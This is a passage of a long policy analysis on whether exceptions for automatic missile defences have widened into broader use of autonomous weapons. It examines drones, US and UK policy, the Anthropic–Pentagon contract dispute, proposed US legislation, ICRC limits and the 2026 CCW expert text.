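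Bode and Watts chose to study accidents because accidents produce records. They have no count of successful interceptions or of the times an operator stopped a wrong shot. The operator's veto is very valuable if crews have stopped ten mistakes for every one they let through, but "meaningless" is about right if they have stopped none. Armed forces could probably work out the ratio from their own logs, but outsiders can't.

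The study also contains no direct evidence that air defence shaped policy on other weapons, such as an official citing the Phalanx when relaxing a rule for drones. The closest evidence is a 2020 statement, quoted by Watts, in which the American delegation to the CCW talks in Geneva told other governments that there had been "substantial State practice" in using autonomous functions in weapons for decades. The United States was using existing weapons as a precedent, as Bode and Watts would expect. But it did so openly, where other states could object, and it might have taken the same position even if the Phalanx had never existed.

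## Whether autonomy has spread beyond missile defence

Autonomous weapons with other purposes are as old as modern missile defence. The US Navy fielded the CAPTOR mine, which selected its own submarine targets, in 1979, a year before the Phalanx gun. The existence of such a weapon therefore does not prove that autonomy has spread. Evidence of spread would be growth in the number of these weapons or in the types of target they may attack. To show creep, the evidence would also have to connect that growth to the exception for missile defence.

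The evidence varies in quality. Some of it consists of manufacturers' claims that a weapon can find and attack targets alone, and some concerns what a weapon's design makes possible. Records of people using a weapon that way in combat are much rarer, and public arguments often treat marketing claims as if they were evidence of such use.

### Drones that wait for a target

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Israel Aerospace Industries has sold one called the Harpy since the 1990s. The Harpy homes in on the signals of enemy radars and doesn't need a person to choose which radar to attack, so it is autonomous under the American definitions. Its users send it out to attack, not to defend a ship or base.

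*Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes a smaller version, the Mini Harpy, which has a range of 100 km and can stay in the air for two hours. The manufacturer says it "loiters in the air waiting for the target to appear" and then destroys it within seconds.

The usual argument for automatic fire doesn't fit a weapon that can wait for two hours. A better argument is that jamming may cut the operator's link, or that a radar crew may switch off their radar before the operator can respond. Radars are also easier to recognise than most targets because they emit a distinctive signal. But a strike on a radar could kill its crew, if it has one, and could harm people in a hospital if the crew has parked the radar beside it.

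Slijper also discusses the Kargu, a small Turkish drone. Its maker, STM, claimed that the drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of the target coordinates". This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the person who enters the coordinates chooses where the drone will strike, much as a gunner does with a guided shell. Facial recognition would matter more, since it would let the drone search for a person. STM was still developing that feature in 2019, and Slijper's evidence for it is the company's own account.

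PAX asked 50 arms companies about their policies and ranked 30 of them as "high concern". A company received that ranking if it worked on relevant technology and gave no meaningful answer to the questionnaire, so the ranking partly reflects failure to answer. Slijper is probably right that more companies and countries were working on autonomy than a decade earlier, but that doesn't show that missile defence led to the increase.

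### The Marines' counter-drone gun

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a robotic gun mount, for its lightest air defence system. That system is a pair of all-terrain vehicles, one for command and one carrying electronic equipment to stop drones (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Bullfrog adds a computer-aimed machine gun that fires 850 rounds a minute. Military Times (2026) links the purchase to the high cost of countering cheap drones. The manufacturer says the gun can destroy a drone for as little as $10, while the missiles now in use can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

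Descriptions of the Bullfrog gun's autonomy conflict. Its manufacturer, Allen Control Systems, calls it an "autonomous weapon system" in its press release. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by a law lecturer, treats it as an example of autonomous weapons already in the field. But according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*, the gun finds, identifies and tracks targets, then presents them to an operator, who has to approve firing. A weapon used that way is semi-autonomous under the American definitions.

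The company also told reporters that the Bullfrog has "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets", including people. This wording suggests that software stops the gun from firing by itself, so new software might allow it to. If so, the Bullfrog is a good example of a weapon whose use could widen through a change of settings. The company's footage shows the gun switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground.

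The Marines could let the gun fire automatically at drones or at people, but the case for each is very different. A drone flying at 150 km/h crosses the gun's 800 m range in about 19 seconds, so a swarm could easily overwhelm one operator. The directive's exemption for supervised defences might cover automatic fire in that case. That argument does not support automatic fire at a person walking towards a checkpoint, and the exemption excludes people as targets. The Marines have signed a $6.2 million prototype contract, but there is no public evidence that they plan either change. The company says the Army and Navy already use the gun, but does not say how much their operators leave to the software.

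### Drones in Ukraine

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. The figure includes casualties from drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, so it does not measure autonomy.

Many of the drones that people call autonomous only finish an attack that a pilot began. The pilot watches a video feed, picks out a vehicle and locks on to it. Jamming may break the pilot's link to the drone as it gets close, but the software on board keeps the drone pointed at the same vehicle. If the link fails 500 m from the target and the drone is flying at 100 km/h, it flies without the pilot for 18 seconds. The pilot has still chosen the target, so this is a semi-autonomous weapon, like a homing missile. But if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle in those 18 seconds, the pilot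 can't call off the attack.

Barrientos writes in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*, an article on the consumer technology site Gadget Review, that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone hunts preset kinds of military target without human confirmation, and that Russia's Lancet drone reportedly has similar abilities. If so, both are autonomous. But the article doesn't identify any attack in which either drone chose its own target.

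Barrientos also quotes a senior British military official who said that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". The official may well have seen evidence that the public hasn't, but "hunting" could also describe a drone with a pilot. A third piece of evidence is a Ukrainian drone that struck an oil facility in Latvia in May, possibly because Russian jamming interfered with it. Even if jamming was the cause, the drone may have got lost, which would be a failure of navigation rather than target selection.

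Drones that pick their own targets are a plausible next step, because software that can follow a vehicle is close to software that can recognise one. There is little public evidence that either army relies on them. The reason for building them is also unrelated to missile defence, since jamming would have given Ukrainian engineers a motive for autonomy even if navies had never bought defensive systems such as Phalanx.

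### Did the Pentagon drop the human-judgment standard?

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

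Hegseth does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment in the public text of the strategy he issued, so he neither repeated the human-judgment standard nor repealed it. In June the White House ordered an update of the directive, which implies that it was still in force. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV that month described the human-judgment requirement as current policy. Human Rights Watch argues that rushing to adopt AI would contravene the standard. That may prove true, but it is a prediction about how officials will behave.

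Critics do have something to worry about in the strategy. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can "waive non-statutory requirements".

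Senior review of autonomous weapons is a non-statutory requirement because it comes from department policy, not an act of Congress. Under the directive, only the Deputy Secretary can waive it, and only for urgent military need. The strategy doesn't say whether the new board can also waive it. If it can, the department has a second way to waive the review, with no stated requirement that the need be urgent. There is no public evidence that the board has waived the review.

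Hegseth also ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, and he issued a classified annex. Human Rights Watch's claim could therefore be true of a document that outsiders can't see. Small Wars Journal says the update to the directive may instead be what relaxes the rules, perhaps for non-lethal or lower-risk weapons.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

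The guidance on counter-drone weapons that Vincent reported in November is a better place to look for creep than the strategy, because it affects individual approvals. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must use earlier approvals and test data to speed up "comparable decisions" and must treat delay as an operational risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need.

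Much of this is sensible. Nobody gains when the Army repeats a safety test that the Navy has already done on the same gun for the same use, and the guidance requires a new safety review if a material change creates a new risk. The danger is that the announcement doesn't define "comparable". Officials also have less time to look up the limits of an earlier approval, because a request goes to the secretary's office if they don't act within 30 days.

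Officials who refuse a request must send written reasons to the department's counter-drone task force. The announcement mentions no equivalent duty for officials who approve one, so approving is less work. This could encourage weak approvals, but the written refusals would also create a record of rejected requests, which researchers have lacked. The department says the guidance doesn't change its rules on how forces use counter-drone weapons in operations.

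### A forecast in the targeting doctrine

In its April targeting doctrine, the Joint Staff raises the possibility of full autonomy but doesn't order it. The Bloomberg report quotes a new chapter on the future, where the Joint Staff writes that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, it warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and makes commanders responsible for following the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide any.

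When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine and the reply can both be accurate, since the chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present. The official also said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". A Phalanx in automatic mode does both, so the statement is true only if the official doesn't count the Phalanx as AI. That is fair for a gun from 1980, but the statement would mislead anyone who took it to cover all American weapons.

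The most important part of the Joint Staff's new chapter is the reason it gives, the speed of warfare in general. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences against attacks that are time-critical or come in large numbers, so the urgency has to come from a particular attack. The Joint Staff's broader reason could also cover an autonomous strike that isn't urgent. The doctrine permits no such strike, but an exception would need a broader reason to grow.

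### Britain's review

Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select targets. Barrientos reports that in February the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems, over concerns that they were not "fit for the current era". He also reports that the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing humans from targeting decisions. The government still says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons.

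Barrientos doesn't quote the minister's words, so it is hard to tell how much Carns was proposing. He may have meant defence against missiles aimed at a warship, which a Phalanx can already provide, or he may have meant attack drones, which would be a large change. The phrase "exceptional circumstances" sets no limit on speed, place or target, so an exception worded that way would be easy to widen. The headline, about strikes with no human intervention at all, overstates what the article reports.

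The minister's openness has some value, because Parliament can ask him about an exception he discusses in public. Britain used to avoid the question by defining autonomous weapons so narrowly that it had none.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star general or admiral. According to The Straits Times, he argued that war was changing too quickly for the department's procedures to keep up, and that the United States needed quantity as well as quality. Vincent reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the department plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

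The command doesn't exist yet, and lawyers and reporters disagree about what creating it requires. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. Congress may still have to grant the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. His planners have written that if Congress doesn't grant them, he can delegate the powers he already has.

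Despite its name, the command is poor evidence that people are losing their part in decisions to fire. Its approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities", which would include an uncrewed boat controlled by a sailor on shore. The mission statement Vincent quotes doesn't cover who approves a shot. Still, more uncrewed weapons will probably mean more requests to let them act alone, particularly where jamming is heavy.

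### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military's classified networks, but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Michael took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and spent about three months negotiating with the company over those limits. The talks are an unusually clear example of a dispute over exceptions to a ban on autonomous weapons, although the ban was set by the supplier and was not a military rule.

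In December, Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if missiles were heading for the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration who said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. A defence official gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic called the claim "patently false" and told Albergotti that every version of the contract language it proposed would have let its models support missile defence.

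They disagree about the phone call but agree that Anthropic was willing to make exceptions. SecurityWeek reported that Michael acknowledged the exceptions Anthropic offered for a missile and a drone swarm. He also told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was open to automation for interceptors in orbit. Michael raised missile defence as a test of the ban, and Anthropic offered to make an exception for it, but the department wanted the whole ban removed.

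Michael objected that he couldn't foresee every use of AI. Another official told Albergotti, "You can’t lead tactical ops by exception." This is a good objection to a rule that would make an officer phone a supplier during an attack. But Anthropic says it proposed a contract that permits missile defence in advance, and the objection is weak against that.

Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Hegseth told Amodei he wouldn't let any company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses. His objection to company control explains the department's position better than the missile does, because it would apply even if the exceptions had worked perfectly. It is also a reasonable principle, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. It leaves open who in government should set the limits. Albergotti cites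 an argument in Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set them rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive.

When Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum in February, the demand was already general policy. In his January strategy, he had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that accepts this wording may help with anything the law allows, and department policy, not law, requires senior review. The main limit on autonomous weapons beyond the law itself is then the department's own directive, which it can change without consulting the supplier.

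Anthropic refused. According to Fortune (2026), President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Human Rights Watch notes that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI quickly signed a deal that included the new wording.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on autonomous weapons than their quarrel suggested. The day before the deadline, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying them. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's remark that he needed a partner for autonomous weapons because "someday it’ll be real", unless Parnell was speaking only about the present. Amodei objected mainly that current AI was too unreliable. In an interview transcript posted by Versolexis, he accepted that democracies might at some point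 need fully autonomous weapons, which he distinguished from the partly autonomous ones in Ukraine. Horowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Pentagon doubted Anthropic would be a reliable supplier, while the company worried about misuse.

Within months, the talks moved from the case of a missile to that of a drone swarm, and then to every lawful use. This resembles a slippery slope, although Michael demanded the last step openly and nobody drifted into it. Volokh expected the first one or two exceptions to do little harm to a rule, but here two were enough to convince a senior official that the rule was useless. A ban that needs a new exception for each reasonable hypothetical is easy to attack, however narrow each exception is.

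### Can a weapon with no supervisor be acceptable?

There are good arguments for more autonomy, and if they are right, its spread isn't necessarily harmful. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) defends even weapons that nobody can watch or recall, on the grounds that people can control them by setting limits before launch.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or launch it only at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. The commander can also rule out some mistaken strikes by limiting the weapon's range, its explosive charge and how long it stays active. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which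 people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that the policy loop is the one that matters.

Wood also objects to campaigners' demand for human control over every individual attack. That standard would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades and that few people find objectionable. Anyone who accepts the Phalanx must therefore either accept that humans can exercise control before the weapon fires or make an exception for it. Wood prefers to change the standard so that no exception is needed.

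Wood's argument works for the cases he describes, but he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, and he assumes that the people using the weapon act in good faith and know its weaknesses. Good faith isn't enough to stop the limits from gradually loosening. Suppose one commander launches the anti-tank weapon only at night, the next launches it at dusk because the nights are short, and a third uses it near a village that wasn't on the original map. All three act in good faith, but by the third launch the limits that made the weapon acceptable are gone. Wood shows that wide use of autonomy can be permissible, but only if somebody maintains those limits.

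### Creep, choice or new technology?

The three-question test gives different results for different cases. The American exemption is assumed here to exist because a person would not have time to respond.

| Case | Does the reason cover it? | Did anyone openly decide? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting drones | No, they can wait for a target | No known use of a missile-defence exception | Autonomy, but not a widened exception |
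| Bullfrog, with an operator approving fire | No exception needed | Yes, the Marines' choice is public | Not creep |
| Ukrainian drones that finish a pilot's attack | No, the reason is jamming | No exception needed under American definitions | Not creep |
| Drones that search for their own targets | No | Unknown | Unproven |
| January AI strategy | No, it concerns the pace of adoption | Yes, though one annex is secret | Open change of policy |
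| Counter-drone approvals | Often, if attacks are fast or large | Yes for the process, unknown for each approval | Possible route for creep |
| April targeting doctrine | Only in part | Deliberate, but not published | Unresolved |
| Minister's remarks in Britain | No clear reason reported | No decision yet | Too early to judge |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not an exception | Yes | Open change of policy |
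| "Any lawful use" contracts | No | Yes | Open change of policy |

People who warn of a slippery slope have little direct evidence of creep in this sense. Human Rights Watch warns of a "dangerous slide", but its main evidence is Hegseth's rejection of Anthropic's terms, a decision he announced publicly. Slijper shows that companies are adding autonomy to many kinds of weapon, but this could happen even without an exception for missile defence.

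The evidence that autonomy is spreading through open choice is much stronger, at least in the United States. Hegseth and President Trump have repeatedly said in public that they want more autonomy, faster, and have given military reasons such as the cost of fighting cheap drones and the progress of rivals.

Even when leaders set a general policy openly, exceptions to it can widen out of public view. A secretary who orders everyone to move faster hasn't decided whether a particular gun may fire automatically at boats. An official will decide that later, perhaps by citing a "comparable" approval, and the decision may never become public.

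New technology best explains why the change came in the 2020s. Missile defences have had automatic modes since about 1980, so those modes can't by themselves explain the timing. More recently, software became much better at recognising objects, drones became cheap, and jamming became common. The Bullfrog fits this explanation well because its makers added computer vision to an ordinary machine gun rather than giving an old missile defence new targets. The exception for missile defences may still have helped by giving officials a precedent and crews some experience with automatic fire, but nobody has shown that it did.

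For about 40 years before that, dozens of countries operated automatic air defences, and most didn't go on to build weapons that searched for vehicles or people. The Harpy and CAPTOR were unusual, and American leaders chose not to field the LOCAAS missile. This history counts against the strongest claims about a slippery slope.

How reassuring this is depends on why armed forces held back. If they thought autonomous attack was wrong or too dangerous, they may hold back now for the same reason. But if they were only waiting for software that could recognise targets such as trucks, their restraint over those 40 years is very weak evidence of what they will do in the next ten.

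## Writing exceptions with firm limits

If armed forces held back from autonomous attack only because their software wasn't good enough, the wording of exceptions matters more now than it used to. Wording can force an official who wants a wider exception to ask for one, though it can't stop a government that openly chooses more autonomy.

Suppose a navy adopts this rule:

> A ship's defences may fire without approval at low-flying missiles faster than 1 km/s, within 30 km of the ship and over open sea. This exception exists because such a missile arrives less than 30 seconds after radar first detects it. A sailor must supervise, and automatic mode may stay on for at most an hour at a time. The exception expires in two years. Anyone who wants to widen it must show that crews can't respond in time without the change.

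### What each limit does

The navy has named one kind of target and still requires the usual approval for everything else. A closed list like this mainly guards against reasoning by analogy. An official can't argue that a drone qualifies because it is much like a missile, since the navy would have to amend the list first. But an enemy may attack with something the list leaves out, such as a swarm of slow drones. The list also needs definitions, since a slow cruise missile and a large attack drone can be almost the same machine.

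Limits on speed, distance and place are useful when a weapon already has an automatic mode. Engineers can build these limits into the software, so a crew that wants to use the mode against boats needs new software instead of a new setting. Numerical limits are also easier to defend if they are based on the threat the weapon is meant to stop. A ship's radar first detects a low missile a little under 30 km away, so the navy can explain why the limit isn't 40 km. The one-hour limit stops a crew that switches the mode on in a crisis from leaving it on for months.

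An expiry date makes officials decide again whether to keep an exception, which helps prevent waivers from becoming routine. But officials can remove the date, as the Pentagon did with its 2012 directive. They may also renew the exception without thinking, because they don't want a ship's defences to lapse during a war. A milder version would let existing ships keep the exception after two years but bar new weapons from using it until the navy renewed it.

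The burden of proof matters most when nobody has good evidence. The limit then stays where it is if the navy must show that it needs a wider exception, but the exception widens if reviewers must show that widening it would be dangerous. The Pentagon's November guidance on counter-drone weapons comes closer to putting the burden on reviewers, since it makes refusing a request more work than approving one.

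When the reason for an exception is written down, reviewers can compare each new request with the first one in the series, not just with the last approval. This lets them notice if small increases have together doubled the limit.

| Tool | Mechanism it addresses | How people could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Analogy | Stretch the meaning of a word on the list |
| Limits on target, area and duration | Existing automatic modes | Change the software without a new decision |
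| Expiry date | Routine waivers, dependence on the weapon | Renew automatically, or delete the date |
| Burden of proof | Small steps, pressure from suppliers | Accept weak evidence |
| Comparison with the original reason | Small steps, analogy | State the reason so broadly that it covers everything |

These tools do little about a rival who gets faster. Wording also has little effect on a crew's habits unless the system enforces the limit by switching itself out of automatic mode after an hour.

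### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, proposed that Congress guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive this minimum if a mission required the waiver, but they would have to notify Congress. The minimum would not apply to defensive systems that must respond without delay.

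The five-second figure comes from research on situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them. The group reads this research as showing that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. The group describes five seconds as a conservative minimum that doesn't guarantee good judgment, because operators also need training and a display that shows why the machine made its recommendation.

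This is weak evidence for a number in a statute. One of the two studies the group cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. A driver looks up at a road full of familiar objects, but a Patriot operator sees symbols that the software has already labelled. Five seconds may be enough to notice that something looks odd, but working out what it is can take far longer. The crew of the *Vincennes* had several minutes to decide and still misidentified the aircraft.

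The group's best evidence about weapons is the Patriot accidents of 2003, but it doesn't fit the proposal well. Americans for Responsible Innovation estimates that less than ten seconds were available before the British Tornado was hit, and argues that nobody can assess and overrule a machine that quickly. By that argument, the proposed five-second minimum looks too short, unless the ten seconds include tracking and the missile's flight. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew mistakenly approved the shot despite having about twelve times the proposed minimum.

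The loss of the American F-18 supports the proposal better. According to the group, an officer ordered launchers to ready status to prepare them, and either didn't know or forgot that this would make them fire automatically. A compulsory five-second pause might have given someone time to cancel the launch.

Two details would decide how much the rule changed in practice. Congress would have to specify what happens when the operator does nothing for five seconds. The group wants semi-autonomous operation to be the norm, which implies that the weapon should not fire. But a manufacturer could read "decision window" as a countdown to an automatic shot, which would leave the operator with only a veto. Congress would also have to specify whether each target gets its own five seconds, because if twenty targets share one window, the operator has a quarter of a second for each.

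### Whether the waiver or the exclusion would swallow the rule

The waiver could easily become routine. The group considers jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a weapon that needs approval is useless once it loses its link. A drone without a link can't receive a decision however long it waits, so every such drone would need a waiver. On a battlefield with constant jamming, commanders would probably issue one waiver for a whole campaign.

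The proposal would also give this power to operational commanders, whereas only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review under the current directive. The proposal doesn't limit how long a waiver can last or specify whether Congress must be notified before or after the attack. Notification still has some value, because Congress could count the waivers and see whether they were becoming normal. Limiting each waiver to 30 days and one named operation would keep most of the flexibility and make it much harder to turn a waiver into a standing permission.

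The exclusion for defensive systems is a bigger problem. It would probably cover Patriot, so the minimum might not apply to the weapon whose accidents the group uses to justify it. The exclusion also depends on the type of system when it should depend on the situation. Some missile attacks leave an operator a minute to decide, but a system excluded as "time-critical" wouldn't have to give the operator any of that time. If Congress instead lifted the minimum only when an attack left less than five seconds for a decision, a Patriot crew could respond to a sudden missile but would still have to wait before firing at a slow, ambiguous aircraft.

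The proposal would sensibly require somebody to justify removing the human. It would also require suppliers to list the uses for which a system is unsuitable before they win a contract, so reviewers could compare later requests with a written limit.

### The HALO Act

In June, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, published a much longer set of rules, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. The bill is a proposal and is not binding. The copy on his website is the version for introduction in the Senate, with its number and committee left blank.

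Schiff borrows many definitions from Directive 3000.09, including the distinction between a particular formation of tanks and a model of tank. But he counts a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the directive requires it to both select and engage them. His wider definition would cover systems that only identify targets, so he has to exempt them later in the bill. His main rules apply only to weapons that use AI, which may leave out older automatic guns, depending on how officials interpret "AI".

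The design rules are firmer than the directive's. A covered weapon must finish its attacks within a set time, area and group of targets, or stop if it can't, and it may not widen those limits itself. A "designated commander" must review any material expansion of the targets or area before the weapon uses force. This directly addresses exceptions that grow through changed settings.

The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Taken literally, this definition could mean a four-star general thousands of miles away. A busy general would presumably approve requests without much scrutiny.

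The bill also contains a version of the lost-link safeguard that the Pentagon dropped in 2023. An uncrewed platform that loses communications may not attack targets that an operator hasn't already selected. But the bill lets the operator select a whole class of targets, such as enemy tanks, so a drone without a link could apparently still hunt for any enemy tank. The Pentagon's 2012 version applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, but it was stricter about what counted as selection.

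### Schiff's exceptions

Some of the bill's exceptions remove only the requirement for senior review. They closely follow the 2023 directive and repeat its weakest clause, which exempts the defence of uncrewed vehicles even when the attack is not urgent.

Schiff adds a useful limit. A supervised defence of a base or crewed ship loses its exemption if it could fire over a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure, and officials must then certify that it can distinguish military targets from civilians. But this limit doesn't apply to the clause on uncrewed vehicles, so the same gun in a busy harbour would need senior review on a crewed ship but not on an uncrewed boat.

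A second set of exceptions goes further and removes the design rules and the bans on certain uses of AI as well as the review. One is for urgent defence, and it has three conditions:

- There is too little time for a person to authorise each engagement.
- Death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result.
- The system is used only against incoming munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars or missiles, or else it falls under a separate item that reads "unmanned aircraft systems".

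Schiff's exception is in some ways the best worded in any of the American texts. It includes the reason for the exception in the rule itself, uses a closed list and excludes attacks likely to kill people. By contrast, the 2012 and 2023 directives never ruled out crewed aircraft as targets.

The item on unmanned aircraft shows how easily a drafting slip can undo a firm limit. Schiff presumably meant to exempt defence *against* drones, but the clause as written exempts drones themselves. A contractor could argue that an armed drone qualifies whenever it has to react quickly and its target is unoccupied. Adding the word "against" would fix this.

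Whether a person has time to approve a shot depends on the attack, but engineers must decide years earlier whether to build in limits on area and targets. Because they can't build a gun that has those limits only during slow attacks, the department would probably treat the whole gun as exempt. The gun would then be free of the limits on time, area and target that make automatic defence tolerable. Schiff could avoid this by lifting only the need for individual approval and keeping the design limits for every weapon. Requirements for testing and reporting to Congress would still apply to exempt weapons.

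The bill has no waiver clause, but one provision comes close. Within about a year of the bill becoming law, the defence secretary would have to check every covered weapon in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that he couldn't certify. But in the same provision, Schiff asks for a justification "for continued use" of those weapons while the department fixes them. He also wants a report every six months on non-compliant weapons still in the field and the reason for keeping each one. A secretary could take this as permission to keep a weapon in use indefinitely by writing a new justification twice a year. An ordinary waiver with an end date would be clearer.

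### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposes two bans and a set of limits on all other autonomous weapons, rather than a general rule with exceptions. As Anews reported in November, it wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. Since 2021, it has said that the limits on the rest should cover the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the presence of civilians, and require effective human supervision.

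This approach needs no exception for missile defence, so there is no list of exempt weapons that could grow. A gun that fires at missiles over open sea isn't aimed at people, and it can meet the limits because they describe much the same conditions that made the gun acceptable.

States that wanted wider exceptions would try to stretch the limits. A state could call a weapon predictable when it is only fairly predictable, or describe a truck as the target and its driver as incidental. The American exclusion of human targets leaves much the same gap, and the ICRC's other limits would have to protect the people inside the vehicle.

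### The experts' text in Geneva

States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a text that sets out "elements" for a possible future instrument but creates no law.

The group describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before the group adopted the text, its chair told delegates for the record, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, that this description should be understood in terms of what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

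Under this definition, a state can't exclude a weapon by calling it defensive. A Phalanx in automatic mode could hit a crewed aircraft, so it would seem to be covered even on a ship that uses it only against missiles. The chair also distinguished a group of targets that personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the machine chooses. This is close to the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

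The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a definition based on capability could include parts of a network simply because they might contribute to an attack. Earlier drafts of the definition covered only components with a "functional" link to the weapon, while the final version requires only that the parts operate together. In a network where any sensor can feed any launcher, officials may not know in advance which combination counts as the weapon. This makes area limits harder to write for networked missile defence, where the radar, operator and launcher may all be in different places.

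The chair told a later meeting that the text requires human judgment and control to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. His summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, also mentions details of how people should exercise that control, but does not mention separate treatment of defensive systems. A flexible standard makes such treatment less necessary, because if control can mean different things for different weapons, a navy can argue that its missile defences already comply.

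The risk then is that states will reinterpret the text, and Turkey did so before it was final. Its delegate stated on the record that one paragraph "does not preclude" autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". The delegate added that the references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Self-protection could mean a drone dodging a missile or destroying the launcher that fired it. Turkey's reading doesn't bind other states, and a public record is a better place for it than a classified manual. But it is a broad exception with no limit on speed, distance or target.

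### What the experts took out

The final text is weaker than its drafts. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The group removed references to ethics, design and development, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to the chair, the text still requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

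One of the lost provisions had an unusually well-drafted exception. Under the group's December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), states were to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. They could keep such weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures, in the smallest quantity necessary, and had to destroy them once that purpose ended.

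The chair removed what appears to be a later version of this paragraph. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for more work.

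### Two more years

The CCW's review conference met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, as set out in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). States instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

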